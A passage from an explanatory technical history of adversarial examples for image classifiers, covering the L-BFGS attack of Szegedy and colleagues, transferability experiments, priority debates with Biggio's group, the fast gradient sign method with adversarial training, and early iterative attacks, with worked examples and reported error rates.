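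Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they looked for the smallest c, which would be correct if c multiplied the loss instead. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, do multiply the loss by c. Their program starts with a tiny c, doubles it until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halves the interval. It saves time by starting each new attempt from the last change it found.

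Because a deep network's loss is not convex, this method gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest change. If the loss were convex, like a bowl, the method would find the true minimum.

For each value of c, Szegedy and colleagues used an optimiser called L-BFGS. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. A method that also uses how the slope is changing can choose much better steps, but the full table of those changes has one entry for every pair of features. For OverFeat, the ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle attacked, the input has 146,523 numbers, so the table would have about 21 billion entries. L-BFGS avoids building the table by estimating what it needs from the last few steps. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 steps and allowed up to 150 iterations. The version of L-BFGS used in the attack also keeps every pixel within its permitted range. Repeating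 the optimisation for each c makes the attack slow.

### Ostriches and unreadable digits

Szegedy and colleagues measured a change by its distortion, the root mean square change per pixel value:

distortion = √(Σ rᵢ² / n)

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported attacks on several small MNIST models, AlexNet (the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest) and a very large network trained on ten million images from YouTube, with an added classifier for cars. The attacks found an adversarial example close to the original for every image tried, on every network. AlexNet labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two grey levels out of 255. The examples printed in the paper were picked at random.

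Three of the MNIST models had no hidden layers. These softmax classifiers compute one linear score per digit and convert the ten scores into probabilities. The three differed in how strongly training penalised large weights.

| Model | Test error before attack | Average distortion needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear softmax, weak penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear softmax, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
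| Linear softmax, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder layer of 400 units, then softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Accuracy on the altered digits was 0% for the model they were made for, at a distortion of about 0.06 for the weakly penalised linear model and the two sigmoid networks. Digits covered in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 were hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. (Shalizi's slides give the noise as 0.1, which is a slip.)

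The linear case explains much of this contrast. Random noise raises the score through some pixels and lowers it through others, so most of its effect cancels. A change along the weight vector moves the score in the same direction through every pixel. For an image of 784 pixels, it moves a linear score √784 = 28 times as far as typical noise of the same size. Noise of size 1 therefore moves the score about as far as a change of 0.036 along the weight vector, which is less than the average digit needs to be misclassified.

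Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the high nonlinearity of deep networks caused adversarial images, but the table shows that fooling their most accurate linear model took about as little distortion as fooling the networks with two hidden layers. Anyone who had followed the work on spam filters would have expected a linear model to be vulnerable, since the size of the smallest change that evades one is its score divided by the norm of its weights. Penalising the weights more than doubled the distortion needed, but it also nearly tripled the error on unaltered images.

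Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that adversarial images for linear models are not like those for deep networks. On MNIST, a distortion of 0.06 is about 15 grey levels, which is easy to see. The change that fools a linear model there looks roughly like the average digit of one class minus the average digit of the other, whereas the changes that fool ImageNet networks look like random static. This is a fair reason not to treat the linear models as a full explanation of the deep ones, though the two-layer networks on MNIST needed changes just as large.

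Szegedy and colleagues also added altered digits to the training set, continually replacing some of them with new ones. A network with two layers of 100 units then misclassified fewer than 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% when they used only a penalty on the weights. They did not report how well the retrained network resisted a new attack. Shalizi suspected that the training might only be "shifting around the adversarial examples".

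### The same images on other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples were an accident of one network's weights. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network with two layers of 100 units on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the digits altered to fool the first, and the first misclassified 8.2% of those altered to fool the second. Noise of the same size produced error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, hardly more than the networks' error rates on clean digits they had not seen. The alterations therefore carried over to the other network, but for only a few digits in a hundred.

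Error rates rose sharply when they stretched each change to a distortion of 0.1 without altering its direction. Changes made for a network trained on one half of the data then caused error rates of 22% to 50% in networks trained on the other half, while noise of the same size still caused under 3%. A third network, with layers of 123 and 456 units, had been trained on the same half as one of the others. When the stretched changes made for each of these two were tested on the other, the error rates were 96% and 98%, so sharing training data mattered far more than sharing a design.

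Stretching has this effect because the attack stops as soon as the image crosses the first network's boundary. If the second network's boundary lies even slightly farther out in that direction, the second network still classifies the image correctly. The paper's abstract correctly says that the same change "can cause a different network" to err, but the often-cited transferability of adversarial examples was weak in this experiment until the changes were well above the minimum.

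### Adding up the layers

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the source of the instability in the weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For layer k, it is the smallest L_k such that

‖φ_k(x + r) − φ_k(x)‖ ≤ L_k‖r‖ for all x and r

A network applies its layers φ₁ to φ_K in turn, so the whole network can stretch a distance by at most

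L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K

The nonlinear functions that AlexNet applies between its weighted sums never increase the distance between two inputs, so each L_k is at most the largest factor by which that layer's weights can lengthen a vector. These bounds ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and their product over all eight layers is nearly 800,000.

If the right label's score exceeds every other by at least m, no change shorter than m/(√2·L) can alter the label, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, so a small L would guarantee robustness to small changes. But a large bound on L, found by multiplying the layers' constants, does not imply that adversarial examples exist, because the layers may not stretch the same directions. For example, one layer might multiply one feature by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a constant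 of 10, which gives a bound of 100, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

For AlexNet, a lead of 10 would guarantee safety only against changes of length 0.00001 or less, and altering one pixel value by a single grey level is a change of 0.004. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that large bounds prove nothing by themselves, and suggested penalising them during training. Shalizi did not find the explanation persuasive, because a Lipschitz constant describes the worst stretch anywhere in the input space, whereas the puzzle is about what happens near ordinary images.

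### Rare but close to everything

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs have extremely low probability but are "dense (much like the rational numbers)". There is a fraction as close as you like to any number on the line, but a number picked at random has zero probability of being one. This would explain how a network can do well on a test set and still have an error very close to almost every image in it.

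Tanay and Griffin built a classifier from the analogy with rational numbers. It labels a number positive if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational, and negative otherwise. It is never wrong on random numbers, yet each of them has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. They then asked why training would produce such a strange classifier, and found no mechanism in the 2013 paper.

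Taken literally, the conjecture cannot be right. The scores of these networks change continuously with the pixels, so if the correct label scores highest for an image, it also scores highest throughout a small region around that image, and the region contains no errors. By the same argument, an image that the network clearly mislabels is surrounded by a region of mislabelled images. Tabacof and Valle measured the size of such regions by adding random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three models, with 100 noisy copies at every noise level. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial change to move images completely out of the adversarial region, especially on ImageNet. The correctly labelled originals were even more stable.

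The looser reading, that errors are rare but near most images, has lasted better. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found a small adversarial change for 94.2% of the ImageNet images they tried on a standard network. They then gave each of these images 2,000 random changes of up to ten times that length, and only 2.5% of the images were ever mislabelled. They also proved that the chance of random noise crossing a flat boundary close to an image shrinks exponentially with the number of features. Random testing can therefore miss errors close to an image even if they don't lie in strange pockets.

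*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a related effect, in which even a small set of errors can lie close to many points in a high-dimensional space. It treats this as a warning about geometry, since real images don't fill the space evenly. Researchers also dispute whether the errors must be improbable inputs. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) reviews work that found adversarial examples in regions where the data are dense, and notes other evidence that seems to support the opposite view.

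Shalizi's own explanation, which he presented to a reading group in November 2014, was "be careful what you wish for". Networks are trained to do well on a finite collection of images with big gaps around each of them. That goal doesn't include continuity over small distances, so the network is doing what its designers trained it to do. A member of his audience, Martin Azizyan, added that a classifier could get a dense subset of inputs wrong without affecting its average error. Shalizi agreed, but implied that it would be hard to prove that a countable dense subset of adversarial images exists.

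### Who discovered adversarial examples

Biggio and colleagues presented their attack at a conference in Prague in September 2013. Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper on 21 December. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the Szegedy paper, later called the discoveries concurrent. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), he acknowledged that Biggio's group published first. He added that his earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an email from 2012, which supports independent discovery.

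The two attacks are mathematically similar. Both hold the model fixed and follow the gradient of its output with respect to the input, and Biggio and colleagues even listed L-BFGS among the optimisers they could have used. The main difference is that Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and pushed the model's score as far as they could within that limit, while Szegedy and colleagues fixed the label and made the change as small as possible. The limit Biggio and colleagues used on their digits was large enough for the changes to be plainly visible.

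Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that an adversarial example should be minimally changed. They argue that a minimal change shows how sensitive a model is, while an attacker would use all the change allowed to get a confident error. The transfer results of Szegedy and colleagues support this argument, since the changes became effective against other networks only after being enlarged. Biggio and Roli also object that minimal changes reveal only an average level of robustness. That is true of the averages that Szegedy and colleagues reported, but the separate distances for each digit image would show how many images withstand a change of a given size, provided the search had found the smallest changes.

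Biggio and Roli also argue that the field began in 2004, with the attacks on linear spam filters. By 2007, researchers were holding workshops on learning against adversaries. Biggio and Roli say that researchers working on deep networks later rediscovered several ideas from this earlier work, including surrogate models and attacks with projected gradients.

When adversarial examples were discovered depends on how the term is defined. Goodfellow, who coined it while helping to write the 2013 paper, originally used it for small changes to images. He now prefers to apply it to any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however large the change. By that definition, a spam message padded with good words is an adversarial example, and Biggio and Roli's date is right.

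Credit for discovering transferability is harder to assign. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with observing it first, while Biggio and Roli claim the first experiment for themselves, at least for models that use the same learning algorithm but different training data. Their earlier paper does include such an experiment, in which the surrogate models shared no training files with the target. The surrogates learned from labels supplied by the target, but a footnote reports similar results with the files' true labels, so the attack did not depend on the target's labels. Szegedy and colleagues added evidence that attacks transfer between networks of different designs.

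Other parts of their work had no precedent in the security papers. The only neural networks that Biggio and colleagues had attacked were small ones that took keyword counts as input, and their altered digits fooled only a linear model. Szegedy and colleagues fooled some of the best image classifiers of the day with changes that people could hardly see, and could choose which wrong label the classifier gave. The timing also helped the paper attract interest. Goodfellow recalls that until about 2013, mistakes were so common in machine learning that few people were interested in another way to cause them. An error close to every image was much more surprising in a network that rivalled people on the standard tests. In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to "spawn the area of adversarial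 attacks" (ICLR, 2024), although researchers had studied attacks on spam and malware detectors for a decade before the paper appeared.

The two groups of researchers had little contact at first. In his slides of November 2014, Shalizi wondered whether other types of classifier had the same weakness and wrote that "someone should try this for a support vector machine", an experiment that Biggio and colleagues had published fourteen months earlier.

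## The fast gradient sign method, 2014

By late 2014, researchers could fool every image classifier they tried, but the search took many gradient computations per image and nobody had a good explanation of why it worked. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear classifiers, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suspected the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. This argument led to a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which made it practical to train deep networks on attacked images.

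### Small changes in many features

An ordinary image file cannot record brightness differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier therefore has no good reason to label two images differently if no pixel differs by more than that. A linear classifier may do so anyway. If an attacker adds a change η to the input x, the weighted sum becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε. The best choice is +ε wherever the weight is positive and −ε wherever it is negative, or η = ε·sign(w). Every feature then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

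w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmd

where d is the number of features and m is their average absolute weight. This is the dual-norm formula for linear filters, applied to the ℓ∞ norm. Goodfellow and colleagues drew attention to the factor d. Adding features leaves the largest change to any one feature at ε, but the shift in the score keeps growing.

In the made-up example below, every weight is +0.1 or −0.1 and ε is 0.01. The third column gives the typical shift if the attacker picks the signs at random. The last column gives the typical spread of scores among unaltered images, assuming pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3.

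| Features | Shift, signs matched to weights | Typical shift, random signs | Spread of ordinary scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.095 |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| 150,000 (an ImageNet photograph) | 150 | 0.39 | 12 |

The spread matters because a shift of 150 would be harmless if scores ordinarily varied by thousands. The matched change moves the score by about a tenth of the ordinary spread with ten features, nearly the whole spread with 784, and about 13 times the spread with 150,000. The attack's effect relative to the ordinary spread therefore grows with the square root of d, more slowly than the shift εmd, which grows in proportion to d. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be bright or dark together, which can make the ordinary spread larger than in the table.

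Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. The model responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even if another signal is much stronger. A month earlier, David Choi had made a related suggestion at Shalizi's reading group, according to *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*. He pointed out that most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface, so most images might lie close to some decision boundary.

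A spammer who adds good words exploits the same sum by changing a few features a lot, rather than every feature slightly. Suppose the 784 features in the table were words, each absent or present. To shift the score by 0.78, the spammer would add eight words with a helpful weight of 0.1, changing eight features by 1 each. The image attacker changes all 784 features by 0.01 each, for a total change of 7.84, almost the same as the spammer's 8. The spammer benefits more from uneven weights. If one helpful weight rose to 0.8, the spammer would need only that word, but the image attacker's shift would grow by just 0.007.

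Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested whether small changes add up like this in real networks. They let an attack change only a randomly chosen share of an image's features. In a linear model, halving that share and doubling ε should leave the attack about equally strong. On an ImageNet network with 150,528 input values, the success rates for different shares nearly coincided when plotted against ε times the share. The same held on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they limited the change in ℓ2 instead, the success rate depended on ε times the square root of the share, again as expected for a linear model. They kept image size fixed, however, so the experiment does not show that larger images are more fragile.

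### Deriving the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are nearly so because designers choose nearly linear parts to make training easier. The most common hidden unit, the ReLU, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Designers who use S-shaped curves try to keep the units in the steep, nearly linear middle, because the flat regions slow training, as they slowed Biggio and colleagues' attack on small networks.

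If the network is nearly linear around an image, the attacker can replace its loss with a straight-line approximation:

loss(θ, x + η, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)

The first term on the right does not depend on η. The second is a weighted sum of the changes, with the input gradient in place of the weights, so the earlier argument applies and the best change is ε times the sign of each gradient entry. This gives FGSM:

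x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

Suppose three pixels have gradient entries 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. FGSM changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.09. A step along the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, changes them by +0.1, −0.075 and +0.05, for a predicted rise of 0.0725. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel less than the limit allows, even if its gradient entry is small.

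FGSM is faster than the L-BFGS search because it needs far fewer gradients, only one per image. However, it doesn't search for the smallest change. It uses the whole perturbation budget in one step and may still fail to cause a misclassification.

For logistic regression with two classes, FGSM finds the worst change exactly. With y equal to +1 or −1, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b)))

which rises whenever y(w·x + b) falls. The loss is curved, but it depends on the image only through a linear score, and FGSM lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, the most that the budget allows. The change is the same for every image in a class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits attacked with ε = 0.25.

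In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss at a rate of 1 for the first 0.1, until a hidden unit switches on, and then lowers it at a rate of 3. With ε = 0.25, FGSM still moves the pixel by the full 0.25, and the loss falls by 0.35 overall. How often this happens depends on how far the straight-line approximation holds, which only experiments can show.

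### Error rates and visible changes

These are the results for the main models, none of which was trained on attacked images. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its predicted label.

| Model | ε | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, softmax with no hidden layer | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
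| MNIST, RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error rate of 90%, so the maxout networks did about as badly as guessing while assigning very high probabilities to their answers. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence for their explanation, since a one-step attack should work only if the loss is close to linear over the length of the step.

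They also used FGSM to test two other explanations. One was that the errors come from quirks of individual networks, which should disappear when many networks are averaged. An average of twelve maxout networks still mislabelled 91.1% of the digits attacked with ε = 0.25, and 87.9% when the attack used the gradient of only one network. The other was that a model would resist attack if it learned what digits look like, and not just how to separate them. One such generative model, the MP-DBM, mislabelled 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of attacked ones.

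The RBF network was the exception. Its units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern, so its average confidence fell from 60.6% on ordinary digits to 1.2% on the attacked digits it misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that nonlinear models can resist attack but generalise poorly. The deeper models they trained with enough of this nonlinearity to resist attack made many errors even on the training data. The evidence of resistance is limited to FGSM, though. Han and Rubinstein's later work on RBF machines shows that a classifier can withstand a simple gradient attack and still be fooled every time by a better attack.

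The MNIST budget of 0.25 allows clearly visible changes. Every pixel can change by about 64 of 255 grey levels, which turns parts of the black background clearly grey. The budget is also about four times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues had needed to fool small networks on the same digits. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. That is a reasonable argument for expecting a classifier to give the right label, but it differs from their paper's opening argument, which is about precision.

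Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, show that MNIST is unusual in that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly black or white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore undoes most of any attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.3. With rounding added, a network they had trained in the ordinary way mislabelled at most 11.4% of digits under a stronger attack than FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

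The CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 0.1 is harder to interpret because Goodfellow and colleagues had preprocessed the images so that their values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The budget is therefore a fifth of a standard deviation and does not correspond to 25 grey levels.

The best-known example does fit the argument about precision. In a figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the ImageNet network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM change with ε = 0.007, about one grey level on the network's input scale, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of changes alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

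The panda is a single photograph, and the paper gives no error rate for ImageNet. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) later measured one for another network, Inception v3, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. FGSM raised its error rate from about 22% to between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels, so a budget sixteen times larger made little difference. In a linear model, a larger budget would keep moving the score in the same direction, so the one-step approximation seems to become much less useful within a few grey levels of the image. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, reported more direct evidence against the assumption that networks are close to linear there.

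### Training on attacked images

Szegedy and colleagues had already added adversarial digits to a training set, but generating them with L-BFGS was too slow for experiments with large networks. FGSM roughly doubles or triples the work of each training step instead. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on the attacked image:

½·loss(θ, x, y) + ½·loss(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)), y)

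The program recomputes the attack on every image as the weights change, so the network always trains against attacks on its current version. The sign function is flat except at zero, where it jumps, so each update treats the attacked image as fixed and can't account for how the attack will change with the new weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried smoother attacks that would let training account for this change, but training on those attacks improved test accuracy less.

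For logistic regression, the worst-case loss has a closed form, since the attack always lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁:

average over (x, y) of ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

The published formula also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only when y = 1. The formula treats the case where each example has its own perturbation budget, which Xu and colleagues had set aside in their work on support vector machines.

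The formula resembles ordinary training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, but the penalty is inside the logarithm. Here are the losses for three examples when ε‖w‖₁ is 2, compared with adding a penalty of 2 to the ordinary loss:

| y(w·x + b) | Ordinary loss | Loss under attack | Ordinary loss plus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 (clearly wrong) | 5.007 | 7.001 | 7.007 |
| 1 (barely right) | 0.313 | 1.313 | 2.313 |
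| 10 (clearly right) | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 2.00005 |

Once an example is far enough on the correct side of the decision boundary, the attack adds almost no loss. The ℓ1 penalty does not depend on how far examples are from the boundary. If a model fits its training data badly, training on attacked inputs acts like the ℓ1 penalty and makes the fit even worse.

With more than two classes or with hidden layers, an ℓ1 penalty overstates the attacker's power even more, because no single change to the input can line up with every unit's weights at once. Training maxout networks on FGSM images worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was too strong and left training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but did not improve accuracy on new digits.

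The first benefit of training on FGSM images was better accuracy on ordinary ones. The maxout network already used dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Adding attacked digits cut its test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. It still made errors on attacked training digits, so Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged each layer from 240 to 1,600 units. They also chose when to stop training based on the error on attacked validation digits, which kept changing after the ordinary validation error had levelled off. Test error averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for the same large network trained without attacked digits. The 0.782% average was the best reported for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, but was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

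The second benefit was greater resistance to FGSM. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained two more networks on digits with random noise to find out whether any disturbance of the training images would have worked as well. For the first network, they randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel, and it misclassified 86.2% of FGSM digits. For the second, they added a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel, and it misclassified 90.4%. Noise of the same maximum size therefore gave almost no protection. Random changes mostly cancel in a linear score, and about half the time what remains makes the image easier to classify. They likened training on attacked images to searching through the noisy versions of an image for the hardest ones.

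Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy thought that some models could not benefit from adversarial training. A linear classifier cannot keep its scores constant around each training image while giving different scores to different images. A network with a hidden layer can if it has enough units, though the theorem that proves this does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

### Wide regions of error

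Goodfellow and colleagues tested Szegedy and colleagues' conjecture that errors lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among the images. They moved a handwritten 4 along its FGSM direction and plotted the maxout network's ten scores as ε changed. The scores followed nearly straight segments. Once ε was large enough, the network mislabelled the digit across a wide range of values, and its scores became more extreme as the image moved further away. This suggests that the errors fill broad regions, since an attack aimed at a tiny pocket would have to stop at just the right point. The published plot shows only one digit, but the high error rates at a fixed ε support the same conclusion, because a step of fixed length would rarely land in a tiny pocket.

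In a nearly linear model, the attack direction also need not match the gradient exactly. Any change whose dot product with the gradient is positive raises the loss, and a large enough change of this kind can change the label. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how much choice of direction this gives the attacker. If a step straight along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as needed, then in a linear approximation, up to 25 steps of the same length, all at right angles to one another, can each raise it enough. In general, the maximum number of such steps is the square of the factor by which the gradient step exceeds the needed increase.

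For a network without convolutions, they found an average of about 44 such directions per MNIST digit, using changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 5. About 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to length 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the image, they found fewer directions, with an average of 15 that fooled the first network and two that also fooled the second.

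### Why other models make the same mistake

Wide regions help explain why an adversarial example for one model often fools another, because two wide regions are more likely to overlap than two small pockets. They don't explain why different models often give it the same wrong label. To explain this, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. That classifier's weights would be similar across different samples of the data, so a change matched to them would work on all the networks.

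To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. Among the digits that the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Most of that difference arose because the softmax classifier misclassified more of these digits overall. When the maxout network and the shallow model were both wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

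The higher agreement with the linear model supports the proposal, but the RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret. If all nine wrong labels were equally likely, agreement by chance would be about 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network also has a strong linear component. The agreement could also arise because some digits look alike, so that models of any type tend to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Goodfellow and colleagues said that their proposal explained only part of the shared errors.

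Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues also showed that adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. They built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one, though both were accurate and easy to fool directly.

### A second step

Goodfellow and colleagues described their adversarially trained network as "somewhat resistant". Its 17.9% error rate is for the same one-step attack used in training, and they did not report results for attacks with more steps. A network can do well on this test because it has no errors within the perturbation budget, or because its loss curves so sharply near each image that a single gradient step no longer reaches the errors.

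One of the paper's results gave some evidence for the second possibility. Digits attacked using the gradient of the original network, which had not been trained on attacks, caused an error rate of 19.6% in the new network, slightly more than the 17.9% from attacks using the new network's own gradient. Knowing the target's gradient should help an attacker, so the higher error rate with the original network's gradient suggests that the new network's gradient had become a worse guide to attacking it.

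Kurakin and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy in 2016, when they trained Inception v3 on a one-step attack similar to FGSM that targets the label the network rates least likely. With a budget of 16 grey levels, this training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%. They then attacked the network in 20 steps of one grey level each, recomputing the gradient at each step. Under this attack, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network with ordinary training.

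*Ensemble Adversarial Training* traces the failure to curvature close to the image. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues used half of the allowed perturbation for a random step and the other half for a gradient step. Against the same trained network, this raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, so training had weakened the original attack without removing the errors. Two gradient steps without the random start reached only 58.3%, so near the original image a random direction was more useful to the attacker than the gradient.

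A model trained on FGSM images can also score well because of a flaw in the test. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and a network can learn to recover the label from the resulting pattern. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. On ImageNet, it made a network trained on FGSM images more accurate on attacked photographs than on ordinary ones. They re-examined the 2014 MNIST network and found label leaking there too, but it affected at most 79 of the 10,000 test digits, far too few to explain the network's drop in error.

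## Iterative attacks and the failure of defensive distillation, 2015–2017

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. Networks trained on FGSM images resisted that single step but had almost no resistance to an attack that took 20 smaller steps. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers developed several attacks that correct their direction after each step, and Carlini and Wagner used one of them to defeat defensive distillation, which had seemed close to perfect.

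### Why one step can miss

FGSM can overshoot because the gradient changes as the input moves. To see how shorter steps help, take a made-up loss that depends on the changes u and v to two features, each limited to the range from −1 to 1:

rise in loss = 2u + v − 4uv

At the original input, the loss rises at a rate of 2 with u and 1 with v, so FGSM raises both features by 1. This changes the loss by 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, so the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. The term −4uv makes each feature's effect depend on the other's value, and by the end of the step, raising either feature lowers the loss.

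Now let the attacker take steps of 0.2 and recompute the gradient, (2 − 4v, 1 − 4u), after each one:

| Step | u | v | Rise in loss | Gradient at this point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | (2, 1) |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.44 | (1.2, 0.2) |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.56 | (0.4, −0.6) |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.92 | (1.2, −1.4) |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.60 | (2, −2.2) |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 2.60 | (2.8, −3) |

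After the second step the gradient for v turns negative, so the attack starts lowering v. If the label changes once the loss has risen by 2, the five short steps succeed where the single step failed, using the same budget.

A trained network's output can change just as abruptly. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a tiny network to output 1 when both inputs were close to 1, and 0 otherwise. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The output was nearly flat over most other inputs, so an attacker could learn little about this jump from a gradient measured there.

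### Many small signed steps

The procedure in the table is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced as a simple extension of FGSM:

x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α·sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₙ, y)) )

Clip moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. With ε = 16, a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level and took ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was fewer, which makes 5 steps for ε = 4 and 20 for ε = 16. Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors also took a step and then returned to the permitted region. Projected gradient descent, as researchers used it on deep networks in 2017, adds little more than a random starting point to this procedure.

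ImageNet has many similar classes, and an attack that only moves away from the right label may turn one breed of sled dog into another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also tried a targeted version that moves towards the label the network rates least likely, y_LL:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ − α·sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₙ, y_LL)) )

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, by the same three researchers, reports the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 network under these attacks. The network's accuracy without an attack was about 78%.

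| ε (grey levels) | One step towards the least likely label | Many steps towards it | Many steps away from the right label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 28.1% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 26.4% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 25.9% |

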